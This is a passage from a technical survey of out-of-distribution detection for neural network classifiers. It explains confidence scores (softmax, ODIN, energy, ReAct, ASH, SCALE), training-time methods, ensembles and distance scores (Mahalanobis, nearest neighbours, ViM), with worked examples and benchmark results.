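Another approach is to add an "unknown" label to the classifier and train it on outliers with that label. The cat and dog classifier then has three logits. Unlike with outlier exposure, its outputs can distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. A blurry animal that could be a cat or a dog would get a probability near 0.5 for each, while an airplane would get a high probability for "unknown". With outlier exposure, both images would get about 0.5 for each animal, so their detection scores would be about the same.

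It is hard to choose what to put in the extra class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unknowns, and tested it on the remaining classes of CIFAR-100, a hundred-class image dataset. The network recognised bottles and cans as unknown, since they resemble cups, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Two classes are a very small sample of everything that is neither a keyboard nor a porcupine, and a broader set of unknowns would surely have caught more. So the test doesn't show how well a carefully built extra class would do. It does show that the method fails because the network learns a boundary between its training examples, and nothing in training determines which side a hamster should fall on.

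### Training without real outliers

Logit normalisation needs no outliers. In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) trace overconfidence to the ordinary training loss. Suppose a training picture of a dog gets logits of 1 for cat and 3 for dog. Doubling them to 2 and 6 leaves the answer unchanged, but raises the probability of "dog" from 0.88 to 0.98 and lowers the loss from 0.13 to 0.02. The network can therefore keep reducing its loss by making its logits larger, even after it has the right answer. In their experiments the logits grew for OOD inputs too, which made the network confident about those as well.

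Their remedy is to divide the logits by their overall length during training. If z is the list of logits and ‖z‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares, the loss becomes

L = −log( exp(z_y / (τ‖z‖)) / (exp(z_1 / (τ‖z‖)) + … + exp(z_K / (τ‖z‖))) )

Logits of 1 and 3 now give the same loss as 2 and 6, so training can lower the loss only by changing the logits' proportions, not by scaling them up. The constant τ sets the length of the rescaled logit vector, which is 1/τ. It has to be small, because with ten classes and τ = 1 the loss could never fall below about 0.80, even if every answer were correct. Wei and colleagues used 0.04 for CIFAR-10.

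With the largest softmax probability as the score, the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets fell from 49.5% to 15.7% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it fell less, from 79.8% to 58.5%, and it barely changed on one of the six datasets, a collection of scenery images. Wei and colleagues also found that the new training improved detection with several other post-hoc scores.

Training with synthetic outliers is a compromise between training with real outliers and training with none. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) presents two ways to make them. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) fits a bell-shaped distribution to the training features of each class and draws artificial feature vectors from its low-probability edge. The network then learns to separate these from the real ones. Dream-OOD uses an image generator to produce full images of things slightly outside the known classes.

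VOS is limited because it never gives the encoder an unfamiliar image. Its artificial outliers are combinations of features that the network already computes. This may be why it helped so little in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC for near-OOD inputs was 0.877, compared with 0.876 for the energy score, a post-hoc score computed from the logits of a normally trained network. On the 200-class subset of ImageNet, their AUROCs were equal to three decimal places.

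### The two approaches side by side

Zhang and colleagues compare about 40 post-hoc and training-time methods under common rules, the widest such comparison. The table shows the AUROC of five of them. "Nearest neighbours" refers to the distance from an input's features to the closest training features.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
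| Largest softmax probability (post-hoc) | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Nearest neighbours (post-hoc) | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH (post-hoc) | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Logit normalisation (training-time) | 0.923 | 0.967 | 0.746 | 0.915 |
| Outlier exposure (training-time) | 0.948 | 0.960 | Not tested | Not tested |

Training-time methods did best on CIFAR-10, where even nearest neighbours, the best post-hoc method for near-OOD inputs, was well behind outlier exposure. On the full thousand-class ImageNet collection, post-hoc methods on a normally trained network gave the best results. ASH was best there but close to worst on CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet result favours some post-hoc methods rather than post-hoc methods in general.

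The ImageNet result is limited evidence because the comparison left out several training-time methods that needed too much computing power. It also left out outlier exposure, because it is hard to find outliers that don't overlap with the test classes when a thousand classes are already known. For some of the methods they did test, Zhang and colleagues only fine-tuned an existing network for 30 passes, and they suggest that more elaborate training may need larger models or more time. On the 200-class subset, where they could test outlier exposure, it did better than the best post-hoc method on near-OOD inputs, with an AUROC of 0.848 against 0.837. On far-OOD inputs it did worse than ASH, with 0.890 against 0.939.

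Wang and colleagues tested outlier exposure at full scale and found that it performed worse than normal training. The new classes to be detected came from ImageNet and from collections of birds, cars and aircraft, and the score was the largest logit. The average AUROC was 0.84 with normal training, 0.81 with photographs of places as outliers, and lower still with 15 million general web photographs as outliers. The photographs of places helped a little on the ImageNet classes, but not enough to make up for the losses on the other collections.

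Their explanation is that outlier exposure works when the training outliers resemble the OOD images the detector will be used on. On the small benchmarks, the closest matches to the OOD test images were usually among the training outliers. On the large ones they often were not, and detection got worse as the distance between the outliers and the OOD test images grew. Zhang and colleagues also found that outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 did best on test images similar to its outliers. The method's early successes were therefore partly due to benchmarks whose OOD images were easy to anticipate.

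Engineers can combine the two approaches. *MARVEL* (2026) notes that features shaped by training-time methods improve post-hoc detectors. Training methods unrelated to detection can also help. Zhang and colleagues got their best near-OOD result on ImageNet, 0.822, by applying ASH to a network trained with AugMix, which distorts and blends training images to make classifiers more robust. ASH alone had reached 0.782. But Krumpl and colleagues found that some of the training recipes that raise accuracy the most make post-hoc detection worse.

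The evidence favours training-time methods when a developer can say roughly what the unknowns will look like. A hospital laboratory may hold a dozen slides each of several rare lung cancers, too few to add the cancers as new labels but possibly enough to use as outliers during training. A carmaker has a harder task because, as Li and colleagues point out, the unfamiliar things on a road differ each time.

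## Confidence scores: reading the classifier's output

The simplest post-hoc detectors use the logits or the softmax probabilities. They rely on the classifier responding more strongly to familiar inputs than to unfamiliar ones, which it often does, but far from always.

### The largest softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the probability of the winning label as the detection score:

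S(x) = max_k p_k(x)

Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that networks tend to give lower top probabilities to inputs they misclassify and to OOD inputs, so they tested the top probability as a score for detecting both. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.93 for separating correct predictions from incorrect ones and 0.95 for separating CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of scenes.

The score is useful only for ranking inputs. A network trained on handwritten digits assigned an average probability of 91% to the digits it predicted for random noise. That is far too high for noise, but the AUROC was still 0.90 because real digits usually got an even higher probability. Ranking worked poorly when the OOD inputs were close to the training data. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text assigned an average probability of 93% to its predictions for words from blogs, and the AUROC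 was 0.61.

Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the high probabilities to the exponential function in softmax. With two labels, a gap of 5 between the logits gives a top probability of 0.993, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs can therefore both have top probabilities close to 1.

### Temperature and perturbation in ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced a detector called ODIN, which makes two changes to this score. The first is to divide the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

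p_k(x; T) = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

Ordinary softmax has T = 1. Liang and colleagues often used T = 1000, which brings every probability close to 1/K. This might seem to destroy the information, but a threshold depends only on the order of the scores, and temperature can change the order. When T is large, the top probability is approximately

(1/K) · (1 + (z_max − z_mean) / T)

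where z_max is the largest logit and z_mean is the average of all K. Suppose one image has logits of 6, 4 and −4, and another has 6, 3 and 3. At T = 1 their top probabilities are 0.88 and 0.91, so the second image scores higher, because its closest rival label is further behind. At T = 1000 the first image scores higher, because its top logit is 4 above the average and the second image's is only 2 above. A high temperature makes the score depend on all the labels instead of mostly on the runner-up.

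The second change is a small adjustment to the image. ODIN calculates how the top probability would respond to a change in each pixel, and moves every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of log max_k p_k(x; T) with respect to x)

It then runs the adjusted image x′ through the network and uses the new top probability as the score, but still takes the label from the original image. The adjustment raises the score of almost any image, but Liang and colleagues found that it tended to raise the scores of ID images more. The adjustment also makes the detector slower, since each image needs a gradient calculation and a second pass through the network.

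ODIN cut the FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with crops from Tiny ImageNet as OOD images. The improvement was proportionally smaller in two other tests. The FPR95 fell from 38.9% to 23.4% for a different network on the same images, and from 83.3% to 44.0% with CIFAR-100 as the training set and shrunken scene photographs as OOD images.

These results depended on OOD examples. For each OOD dataset, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images and chose the T and ε that worked best on them. They report that the choice of tuning images seems not to matter much, but a developer still needs some OOD images. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) instead searches for ε using only ID images.

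### Maximum logit and energy

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and no temperature can recover it. Suppose a classifier with three labels gives one image logits of 4, 1 and 0, and another image logits of 2, −1 and −2. Each logit is 2 lower for the second image, so both images get the same top probability, 0.936.

The maximum-logit score avoids this by skipping softmax and using the largest logit directly. The energy score uses all the logits:

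S(x) = log( exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K) )

The quantity inside the logarithm is the denominator of softmax. For the two images the energy scores are 4.07 and 2.07, so the score keeps the difference in level that softmax discards. The name comes from physics, where "free energy" has the opposite sign, so ID inputs usually have lower free energy and a higher score. (Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes state this the wrong way round.)

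The two kinds of score are closely related:

log(top probability) = z_max − energy score

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) describes the log of the softmax score as a special case of free energy in which the largest logit is subtracted from all the logits, which removes their overall level. In one example, an in-distribution image and an out-of-distribution photograph of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

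The scores also treat ambiguous images differently, as a third image shows:

| Logits | Largest softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.936 | 4 | 4.07 |
| 2, −1, −2 | 0.936 | 2 | 2.07 |
| 4, 4, 0 | 0.495 | 4 | 4.70 |

The third image fits two labels equally well. Its second strong logit adds to the sum of exponentials, so it has the lowest softmax score of the three and the highest energy score. The energy score lies between z_max and z_max + log K, so it stays close to the maximum logit unless many labels are nearly tied.

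It is less clear why the level of the logits should indicate whether an input is familiar. The ordinary training loss is the energy score minus the correct label's logit. Adding the same number to every logit raises both terms equally, so the loss and the predicted label stay the same. Training therefore doesn't directly reward a high level for familiar images. The level still tends to be higher for them as a by-product of training, apparently because unfamiliar objects activate the learned features more weakly.

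A confidence score may help with some OOD inputs and not with others. Li and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and found that switching from the largest softmax probability to the maximum logit lowered the FPR95 from 66.2% to 54.4% on texture images but raised it from 77.4% to 80.4% on new object classes.

### Shaping the activations

ReAct, ASH and SCALE change the features before computing an energy score. They rely on the observation that OOD inputs often produce a few unusually large features in networks such as ResNet-50, whose features are never negative. Because the logits are weighted sums of the features, these few can be enough to produce a confident answer.

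ReAct replaces every feature above a cap c with c. The cap is usually a high percentile of the feature values for ID images, so capping has little effect on them. The last layer then computes logits from the capped features, and the detector computes the energy score from those logits.

ASH, in its most common version, works in three steps:

1. It adds up all the features of the input.
2. It keeps only the largest features, often the top 10%, sets the rest to zero, and adds up what remains.
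3. It divides the first sum by the second to get a ratio r, and multiplies the remaining features by exp(r).

SCALE calculates the same ratio, r, but keeps all the features and multiplies them by exp(r). If the last layer's biases are small, this multiplies all the logits by about the same factor, like giving each input its own temperature. The ratio is near 1 when a few features dominate and larger when the activation is spread over many, so SCALE scales up the logits more for inputs with spread-out activation.

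Suppose input A has features 1.5, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5, and input B has features 3.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Suppose also that the winning label gives every feature a weight of 1 and that the other logits are much lower, so the energy score is approximately the sum of the features. ReAct caps each feature at 2, and the other two methods count only the two largest features.

| Method | Score of A | Score of B |
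|---|---|---|
| Plain energy | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| ReAct | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| ASH | 11.9 | 10.9 |
| SCALE | 17.6 | 12.2 |

Plain energy can't distinguish the two inputs, while all three methods rank A above B. This helps only if ID inputs tend to look like A. In a network where they look like B, the same methods would shift the scores in the wrong direction.

Two studies from the same group show how much the results depend on the network. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) tests the existing methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) tests them on Swin-B, a vision transformer. The table gives the average FPR95 in percent. The columns are not strictly comparable, because the first averages over four OOD datasets and the second over five.

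| Score | ResNet-50 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 64.8 | 61.3 |
| Energy | 57.5 | 78.5 |
| ReAct | 30.8 | 59.4 |
| ASH | 22.8 | 99.5 |
| SCALE | 21.9 | 97.6 |

On Swin-B, the average AUROC was 0.17 for ASH and 0.29 for SCALE, so OOD images usually scored higher than ID images. This is probably because Swin-B's features can be negative, in which case the sums in ASH and SCALE no longer measure how widely the activation is spread.

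### What Catalyst and DAVIS change

Catalyst and DAVIS both use the numbers a network computes just before its features. For each feature, a network like ResNet-50 produces a small grid of numbers showing how strongly the network detects something at each position in the image, then averages the grid to get the feature. The grids (1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 0, 0, 0) both give a feature of 1, although the second has a higher peak.

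Catalyst calculates the mean, the standard deviation or the maximum of every grid. It caps these values so that a few extreme ones can't dominate the sum, then adds them up to get a single number for the image. It multiplies an existing detection score, such as energy, by that number.

One version of DAVIS replaces each channel's average activation with its maximum, and the other adds a multiple of the channel's standard deviation to the average. The detection score is then computed from the original last layer's output on these new features, or from a distance measure applied to them.

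The grids contain useful information that averaging loses. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the energy score had an FPR95 of 35.5%. Multiplying the score by Catalyst's number lowered the FPR95 to 24.9% when the number came from the means, and to 16.6% when it came from the maxima.

But the lost information doesn't explain all of Catalyst's success. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the version based on means reached 28.4% and the one based on maxima reached 29.9%. The means are the ordinary features, so the mean version improved on plain energy by using the same features differently. Combining it with ReAct gave 17.0%, better than SCALE's 21.9%.

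Both methods help less with near-OOD inputs. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, Hassan and colleagues found only marginal gains over SCALE, which they attribute to the similarity of the features. In relative terms, DAVIS cut the near-OOD FPR95 by about a quarter on Swin-B but by less than 3% on ResNet-50. The grids can restore only details that the earlier layers computed and averaging then removed.

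### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network's confidence rises as an input moves further from anything in the training set, though one might expect it to fall. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, and many image classifiers apply it after most of their layers.

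The theorem concerns what happens when an input x is multiplied by an ever larger number α. For almost every x, the probability of one of the labels approaches 1. The proof has three main steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region every ReLU is either on or off throughout, so the logits are a linear function of the input, Vx + a, where the matrix V and the vector a are fixed for that region.
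2. As α grows, αx moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually stays in one for good.
3. In that last region the logits are α(Vx) + a. Each logit changes at a constant rate, and the label with the highest rate pulls further and further ahead of the others.

Suppose that in the last region the logit for "cat" grows by 0.2 for each unit of α and the logit for "dog" by 0.5. Ignoring the constants, the gap between them is 0.3α, so the probability of "dog" is 0.95 when α is 10 and 0.9999997 when α is 50.

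The theorem requires that no two labels have identical rows in V, because their logits could then grow at the same rate and share the probability. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The theorem also requires that the inputs can grow without limit, which matters more in practice. Pixel values lie in a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) adds that confidence can't become arbitrarily high on a bounded range. Multiplying an image by α also just brightens it, which is different from replacing a dog with an airplane. The theorem therefore reveals a flaw in the design of these networks, but it doesn't explain most confident mistakes on ordinary photographs.

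ODIN doesn't remove the flaw. A higher temperature only means that α has to be larger before the probability gets close to 1, and the adjustment to the pixels raises confidence further. The energy score can fail too. If the fastest-growing logit grows at a positive rate, the energy score rises without limit, so an input far enough away scores higher than every training example. If all the logits fall, the energy score falls too and the detector flags the input, but nothing in ordinary training ensures that they fall.

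Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the result to groups of networks and to four measures of uncertainty: the largest softmax probability, the entropy of the prediction (how evenly it spreads over the labels), and two measures of disagreement between networks. They proved that each measure settles at a fixed value as one input value grows and the other inputs stay fixed. They had medical records in mind, where a single measurement may be far outside its usual range. The proof requires every entry of V in the final region to be non-zero, so that the growing value affects every logit.

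Five networks might each become fully confident as an input value grows. If three settle on "cat" and two on "dog", their average prediction stays at 60% and 40% as the value grows further. If all five settle on "cat", it stays at 100%. A constant average could still indicate enough doubt for the detector to flag the input, but the level of doubt depends on whether the networks happen to agree, and it no longer changes with distance. In an experiment on artificial data, Ulmer and Cinà found large areas of constant certainty around the training examples. These were less apparent with an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ.

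They left open whether the result holds for the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that many transformers use.

### Doubt about which label fits

Confidence scores have a more basic problem, which also affects inputs of ordinary size. Softmax probabilities measure label uncertainty, or doubt about which of the known labels fits. A pet classifier may assign probabilities of 0.5 to "cat" and 0.5 to "dog" for a photograph of the two animals side by side, although it was built for such pictures. The airplane from the earlier example got 0.88 for "dog", so any threshold on the top probability that accepts the pet photograph also accepts the airplane.

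Li and colleagues looked for this problem in ImageNet, where many photographs contain objects from several classes but have only one label. They used human annotations to pick out the images to which several labels apply, and tested how well logit-based scores separate these from images of unseen classes. The AUROC was only about 0.6. They chose this subset to be difficult, so the figure isn't typical of ImageNet as a whole, but it shows that false alarms will be concentrated on cluttered scenes, which include most street scenes.

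The energy score avoided this problem in the table of logits above, where it was highest for the ambiguous image, but that example kept the largest logit fixed. The poor results with real images suggest that the largest logit is often lower when several objects compete.

The opposite error, confidence about an unknown class, is also easy to find. The logit-based scores did no better than chance on the "striped" pictures in a texture collection. ImageNet's known classes include zebras and tigers, so stripes may be strong evidence for a known label. In a smaller test, Li and colleagues trained a network to tell cars from trucks and showed it dogs. It labelled many dogs as trucks, with almost the same range of confidence as for real trucks.

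These examples were picked to illustrate a failure, so they don't show how common it is. In a broader test of 14 networks trained or adapted for ImageNet, the average FPR95 across three OOD datasets was 66.5% for the largest softmax probability and over 60% for the other logit-based scores. FPR95 varied considerably between networks. For the largest softmax probability on new object classes, it was 83.2% with a ResNet-18 and still 56.2% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large model that had learned from images across the internet.

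Li and colleagues also tested a language model, BART, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It was right 96.3% of the time on its own kind of text. The OOD inputs were sentence pairs based on image captions and pairs made from questions about Wikipedia articles. According to the paper's table, the FPR95 was between 95.0% and 95.7% for the captions and between 82.6% and 88.4% for the questions. (The paper's text gives a higher figure for the questions.)

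Random guessing would produce an FPR95 of 95%, because the threshold would accept the same share of ID and OOD inputs. But the caption pairs have the same three possible answers as the training data, so this is a covariate shift, and accepting them is a mistake only if BART misclassifies them. The questions come from a different task, so accepting them is better evidence of a failure.

### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

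Many researchers think the remedy is to measure epistemic uncertainty, also called model uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to know which network is right. Aleatoric uncertainty, by contrast, comes from the input itself, as in a picture of a cat and a dog together, and more training data would not remove it. Valdenegro-Toro calls model uncertainty the "premier method" for OOD detection because it should be low for inputs like the training data and high elsewhere.

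A Bayesian method estimates epistemic uncertainty by considering many settings of the weights that fit the training data, instead of only one. An ensemble does something similar with several separately trained networks. The standard formula splits the total uncertainty into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + disagreement

The entropy of a prediction is −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K), which is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when all labels are equal. The disagreement term is the epistemic part. The table shows invented predictions from two networks trained on cats and dogs:

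| Picture | Probability of "dog" from each network | Total uncertainty | Average individual entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog together | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Fox | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Airplane | 0.88 and 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 |

Disagreement between the two networks separates the fox from the picture of two pets, which total uncertainty can't do. It still doesn't flag the airplane, because both networks make the same mistake.

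Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing, using MC dropout, which switches off random parts of one network to imitate an ensemble. Scoring inputs by the entropy of the prediction gave an AUROC of 0.97, but some of the clothing still got very low uncertainty and some of the digits very high uncertainty. He reports very similar results with ensembles.

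Li and colleagues object to using epistemic uncertainty to detect OOD inputs, because it shrinks as the training set grows and leaves fewer plausible settings of the weights. In a simple statistical model, a hundred times as many examples make the uncertainty about each weight about ten times smaller. With unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, the uncertainty would vanish, and a detector that relied on it would find no OOD inputs. Yet an airplane is just as unfamiliar to a classifier trained on a billion pictures of pets as to one trained on a thousand.

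To demonstrate this, they trained a new last layer on the features of a ResNet-18 to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a Bayesian method to track the uncertainty in that layer's weights. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached the performance of a single ordinary network.

Even unlimited training data would not settle a flexible network's answers everywhere, as the objection assumes it would. Two networks can agree on every possible picture of a cat or a dog and disagree about every airplane, and the cat and dog pictures cannot determine which is right. A method that took all such networks into account would remain uncertain about airplanes however many of those pictures it was trained on. The experiment could not show this because its encoder was fixed, so enough data to determine the last layer's weights would also determine that layer's answer for every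 other feature vector.

Some classifiers do remain uncertain far from their data. Hein and colleagues proved this for radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from every example all the bumps fade to almost nothing, so the logits are nearly equal. If r is the distance from an input to the nearest training example, every probability is within ε of 1/K whenever

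r² ≥ (1/γ) · log( A / log(1 + Kε) )

Here γ sets how narrow the bumps are, and A measures how much the bumps' weights differ between labels. More training data may increase A, but A appears only inside a logarithm, so the distance needed grows slowly.

Li and colleagues' argument therefore doesn't rule out epistemic uncertainty in principle, but it is stronger against the methods in common use. The members of an ensemble usually share the same design, training data and training procedure, so they may well learn the same shortcuts and make the same confident mistakes. Encouraging them to differ helps, but it can't ensure that they will differ about a particular unknown object. An RBF network that compares raw pixels has a different weakness, because shifting a picture slightly can change its pixels a great deal without changing what it shows. Comparing features avoids much of this problem,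 but the distances then depend on what the encoder has learned.

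## Distance scores: comparing features with the training data

Distance scores skip the last layer and compare an input's features with those of the training images. A classifier may label an airplane "dog" with high confidence even though the airplane's features are far from those of the training dogs, and a distance score can detect this.

These scores assume that OOD inputs land relatively far from ID inputs in feature space, as Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) state explicitly in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because it optimizes features to separate the known labels, and an unknown object's features can end up anywhere. The ink-marked skin photographs cast some doubt on the assumption, since most detectors did better on the ink that looked like the lesions.

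### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarise the training features with one mean per class and a single covariance matrix, which records how much features vary around their class means in each direction:

μ_c = average of h over the training images of class c

Σ = average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all training images, using each image's own class mean

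S(x) = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The expression after min_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c. The detector computes it for every class and keeps the smallest value. The minus sign gives closer inputs higher scores.

Mahalanobis distance differs from ordinary distance because Σ⁻¹ divides the squared departure in each direction by the variance in that direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 9 and 0.25, and the class mean is (0, 0). The point (3, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 3²/9 = 1, and the point (0, 1) has a squared distance of 1²/0.25 = 4. The first point is three times as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but it scores as more familiar.

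Large departures along high-variance directions therefore add little to the distance. This makes sense if the first feature depends on a dog's pose or the lighting, but it hurts detection if unknown objects differ from dogs mainly in that feature.

Lee and colleagues justify the score through a link with softmax. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same covariance, the label probabilities have exactly the form of softmax. They suggest that a softmax classifier's features might therefore be Gaussian. This is weak evidence, because other distributions can produce the same probabilities. But the algebra shows what the distance adds. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

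hᵀΣ⁻¹h − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. An input can be far from both the cats and the dogs but much closer to the dogs. Softmax depends only on the difference between the two distances, while the Mahalanobis score depends on the smaller one.

With CIFAR-10 as ID and photographs of house numbers as OOD, the plain score had an FPR95 of 45.5%, compared with 67.5% for the largest softmax probability and 13.5% for ODIN. Lee and colleagues reduced this to 3.6% by adjusting the pixels much as ODIN does and combining distances from many layers. Most later studies use only the last layer's features. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that adding features from earlier layers cut the average AUROC from 0.87 to 0.56 on one large ImageNet network.

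The matrix Σ often has no inverse, according to *Igeood* (2022), so implementations use the pseudo-inverse instead. This gives a huge weight to directions in which the training features hardly vary. But if the features don't vary at all in a direction, its weight is zero, and the score ignores any departure in that direction, however large.

### Why the length of the features matters

The Mahalanobis score works well on some networks and badly on others that classify just as accurately. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) investigated this with NINCO, a set of OOD images screened to exclude ImageNet's classes. The FPR95 was 31.3% for one vision transformer but 58.2% for another, SwinV2-B, which was the more accurate classifier.

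They traced the problem to the length of the feature vector, ‖h‖. If the features of a class were Gaussian, nearly all of them would have a length close to

√(tr Σ + ‖μ_c‖²)

where tr Σ is the sum of the variances. SwinV2-B's features varied in length far more than this, both within classes and between them. Inputs with short features got small distances whether they were ID or OOD, so the detector accepted many OOD inputs. A likely reason is that some classes have short features and therefore means near the origin, so a short feature vector is never far from all the means.

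Images of a single colour often activate the network weakly and produce short feature vectors, so they can be harder to flag than they should be. Müller and Hein tested three networks on 17 kinds of simple synthetic images, counting an FPR95 of 10% or more as a failure. The Mahalanobis score failed on 5 kinds with one network, 10 with another and 14 with the third.

Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances:

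ĥ = h / ‖h‖

Normalisation removed all the failures on the synthetic images. Across 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets, it lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 of the networks improved. On NINCO, SwinV2-B's FPR95 fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, but the other transformer's FPR95 rose from 31.3% to 35.7%. The second model's feature lengths were already close to what a Gaussian would produce, so normalisation probably discarded useful information without fixing anything.

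### Nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues avoid the Gaussian assumption by comparing each input with individual training images. They normalise the features and measure the distance to the k-th closest training example:

S(x) = −‖ĥ − ĥ_(k)‖

"Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors" scores an input by the distance from its features to those of its kth nearest training image, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet. With a larger k, a few odd training images can't make an unfamiliar input look familiar.

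Normalisation is essential here, as the FPR95 on ImageNet was about 99% without it. ID inputs had longer feature vectors than OOD inputs in the network tested, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in nearly the same direction. Suppose the training features are (10, 1) and (5, 0), an ID test image has features (14, 1), and an OOD image has features (2, 2). With k = 1, the raw distances are 4.0 for the ID image and 3.6 for the OOD image, so the OOD image appears closer to the training data. After normalisation, the distances are 0.03 and 0.67.

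On a CIFAR-10 network, nearest neighbours had an average FPR95 of 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for the Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis score was better on house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%) but much worse on scenes (83.5% against 47.8%). On an ImageNet ResNet-50, nearest neighbours averaged 54.7%, with 10.9% on textures and 78.2% on one collection of scenes.

Sun and colleagues attribute the advantage of their nearest-neighbour method to dropping the Gaussian assumption, but normalisation may explain part of it. Müller and Hein compared nearest neighbours with the Mahalanobis score on the 44 networks, using normalised features for both. Nearest neighbours averaged 48.9%, much worse than the Mahalanobis score's 34.9%, so the Gaussian summary seems useful even when it is only roughly right.

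There is also a proof in favour of nearest neighbours. The distance r to the k-th neighbour gives an estimate of how densely the training features are packed around an input:

estimated density = k / (c · n · r^(m−1))

Here n is the number of training examples, m is the number of features, and c is a constant. Sun and colleagues proved that a threshold on r gives the same decisions as the best possible rule based on this estimate if OOD features are spread evenly over the regions where ID features are rare. This condition excludes the hardest case, in which OOD features lie among the ID features.

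The results can also change with the kind of data. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested both scores on a language model trained to summarise news articles. With features from the part of the model that reads the article, the average FPR95 was 39.7% for the Mahalanobis score and 60.6% for nearest neighbours. With features from the part that writes the summary, the averages were 41.5% and 39.0%, respectively.

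Both scores averaged the features of all the words or word fragments in a text, which can hide differences. Suppose an ID text has two words with features (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an OOD text has two with features (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both texts average to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them. Hofmann and colleagues' own method learns which words to emphasise, and it lowered the two FPR95 figures to 4.7% and 16.3%.

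### ViM and the residual

Distance scores can use differences that the last layer discards. A network with 2,048 features and 1,000 labels has at least 1,048 independent directions in which the features can change without altering any logit. ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the logits with a measure of how far the features depart from their usual directions. It works in four steps:

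1. It shifts the features by a fixed vector o, chosen so that the last layer gives the same logits without its constants b_k.
2. It finds the D directions that account for most of the shifted training features. The residual r is the length of the part of h − o that lies outside those directions.
3. It multiplies r by a constant α, which is the average largest logit on the training images divided by their average residual.
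4. It treats αr as the logit of an extra "unknown" class and raises an alarm if that class's softmax probability is high.

Ranking inputs by this probability is equivalent to using the detection score

S(x) = energy score − αr

The second term penalizes unusual features. Suppose the average largest logit is 12 and the average residual is 4, so α is 3. Two inputs with the same energy score of 12 but residuals of 3.5 and 6 get ViM scores of 1.5 and −6, so ViM separates them where the energy score alone can't.

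The table gives the AUROC on the large ImageNet network that Wang and colleagues used.

| OOD images | Energy | Residual alone | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 0.811 | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.989 |
| Varied web photographs | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.831 | 0.915 |
| Images chosen to fool detectors | 0.636 | 0.816 | 0.804 | 0.839 |
| Photographs of species | 0.845 | 0.768 | 0.857 | 0.893 |

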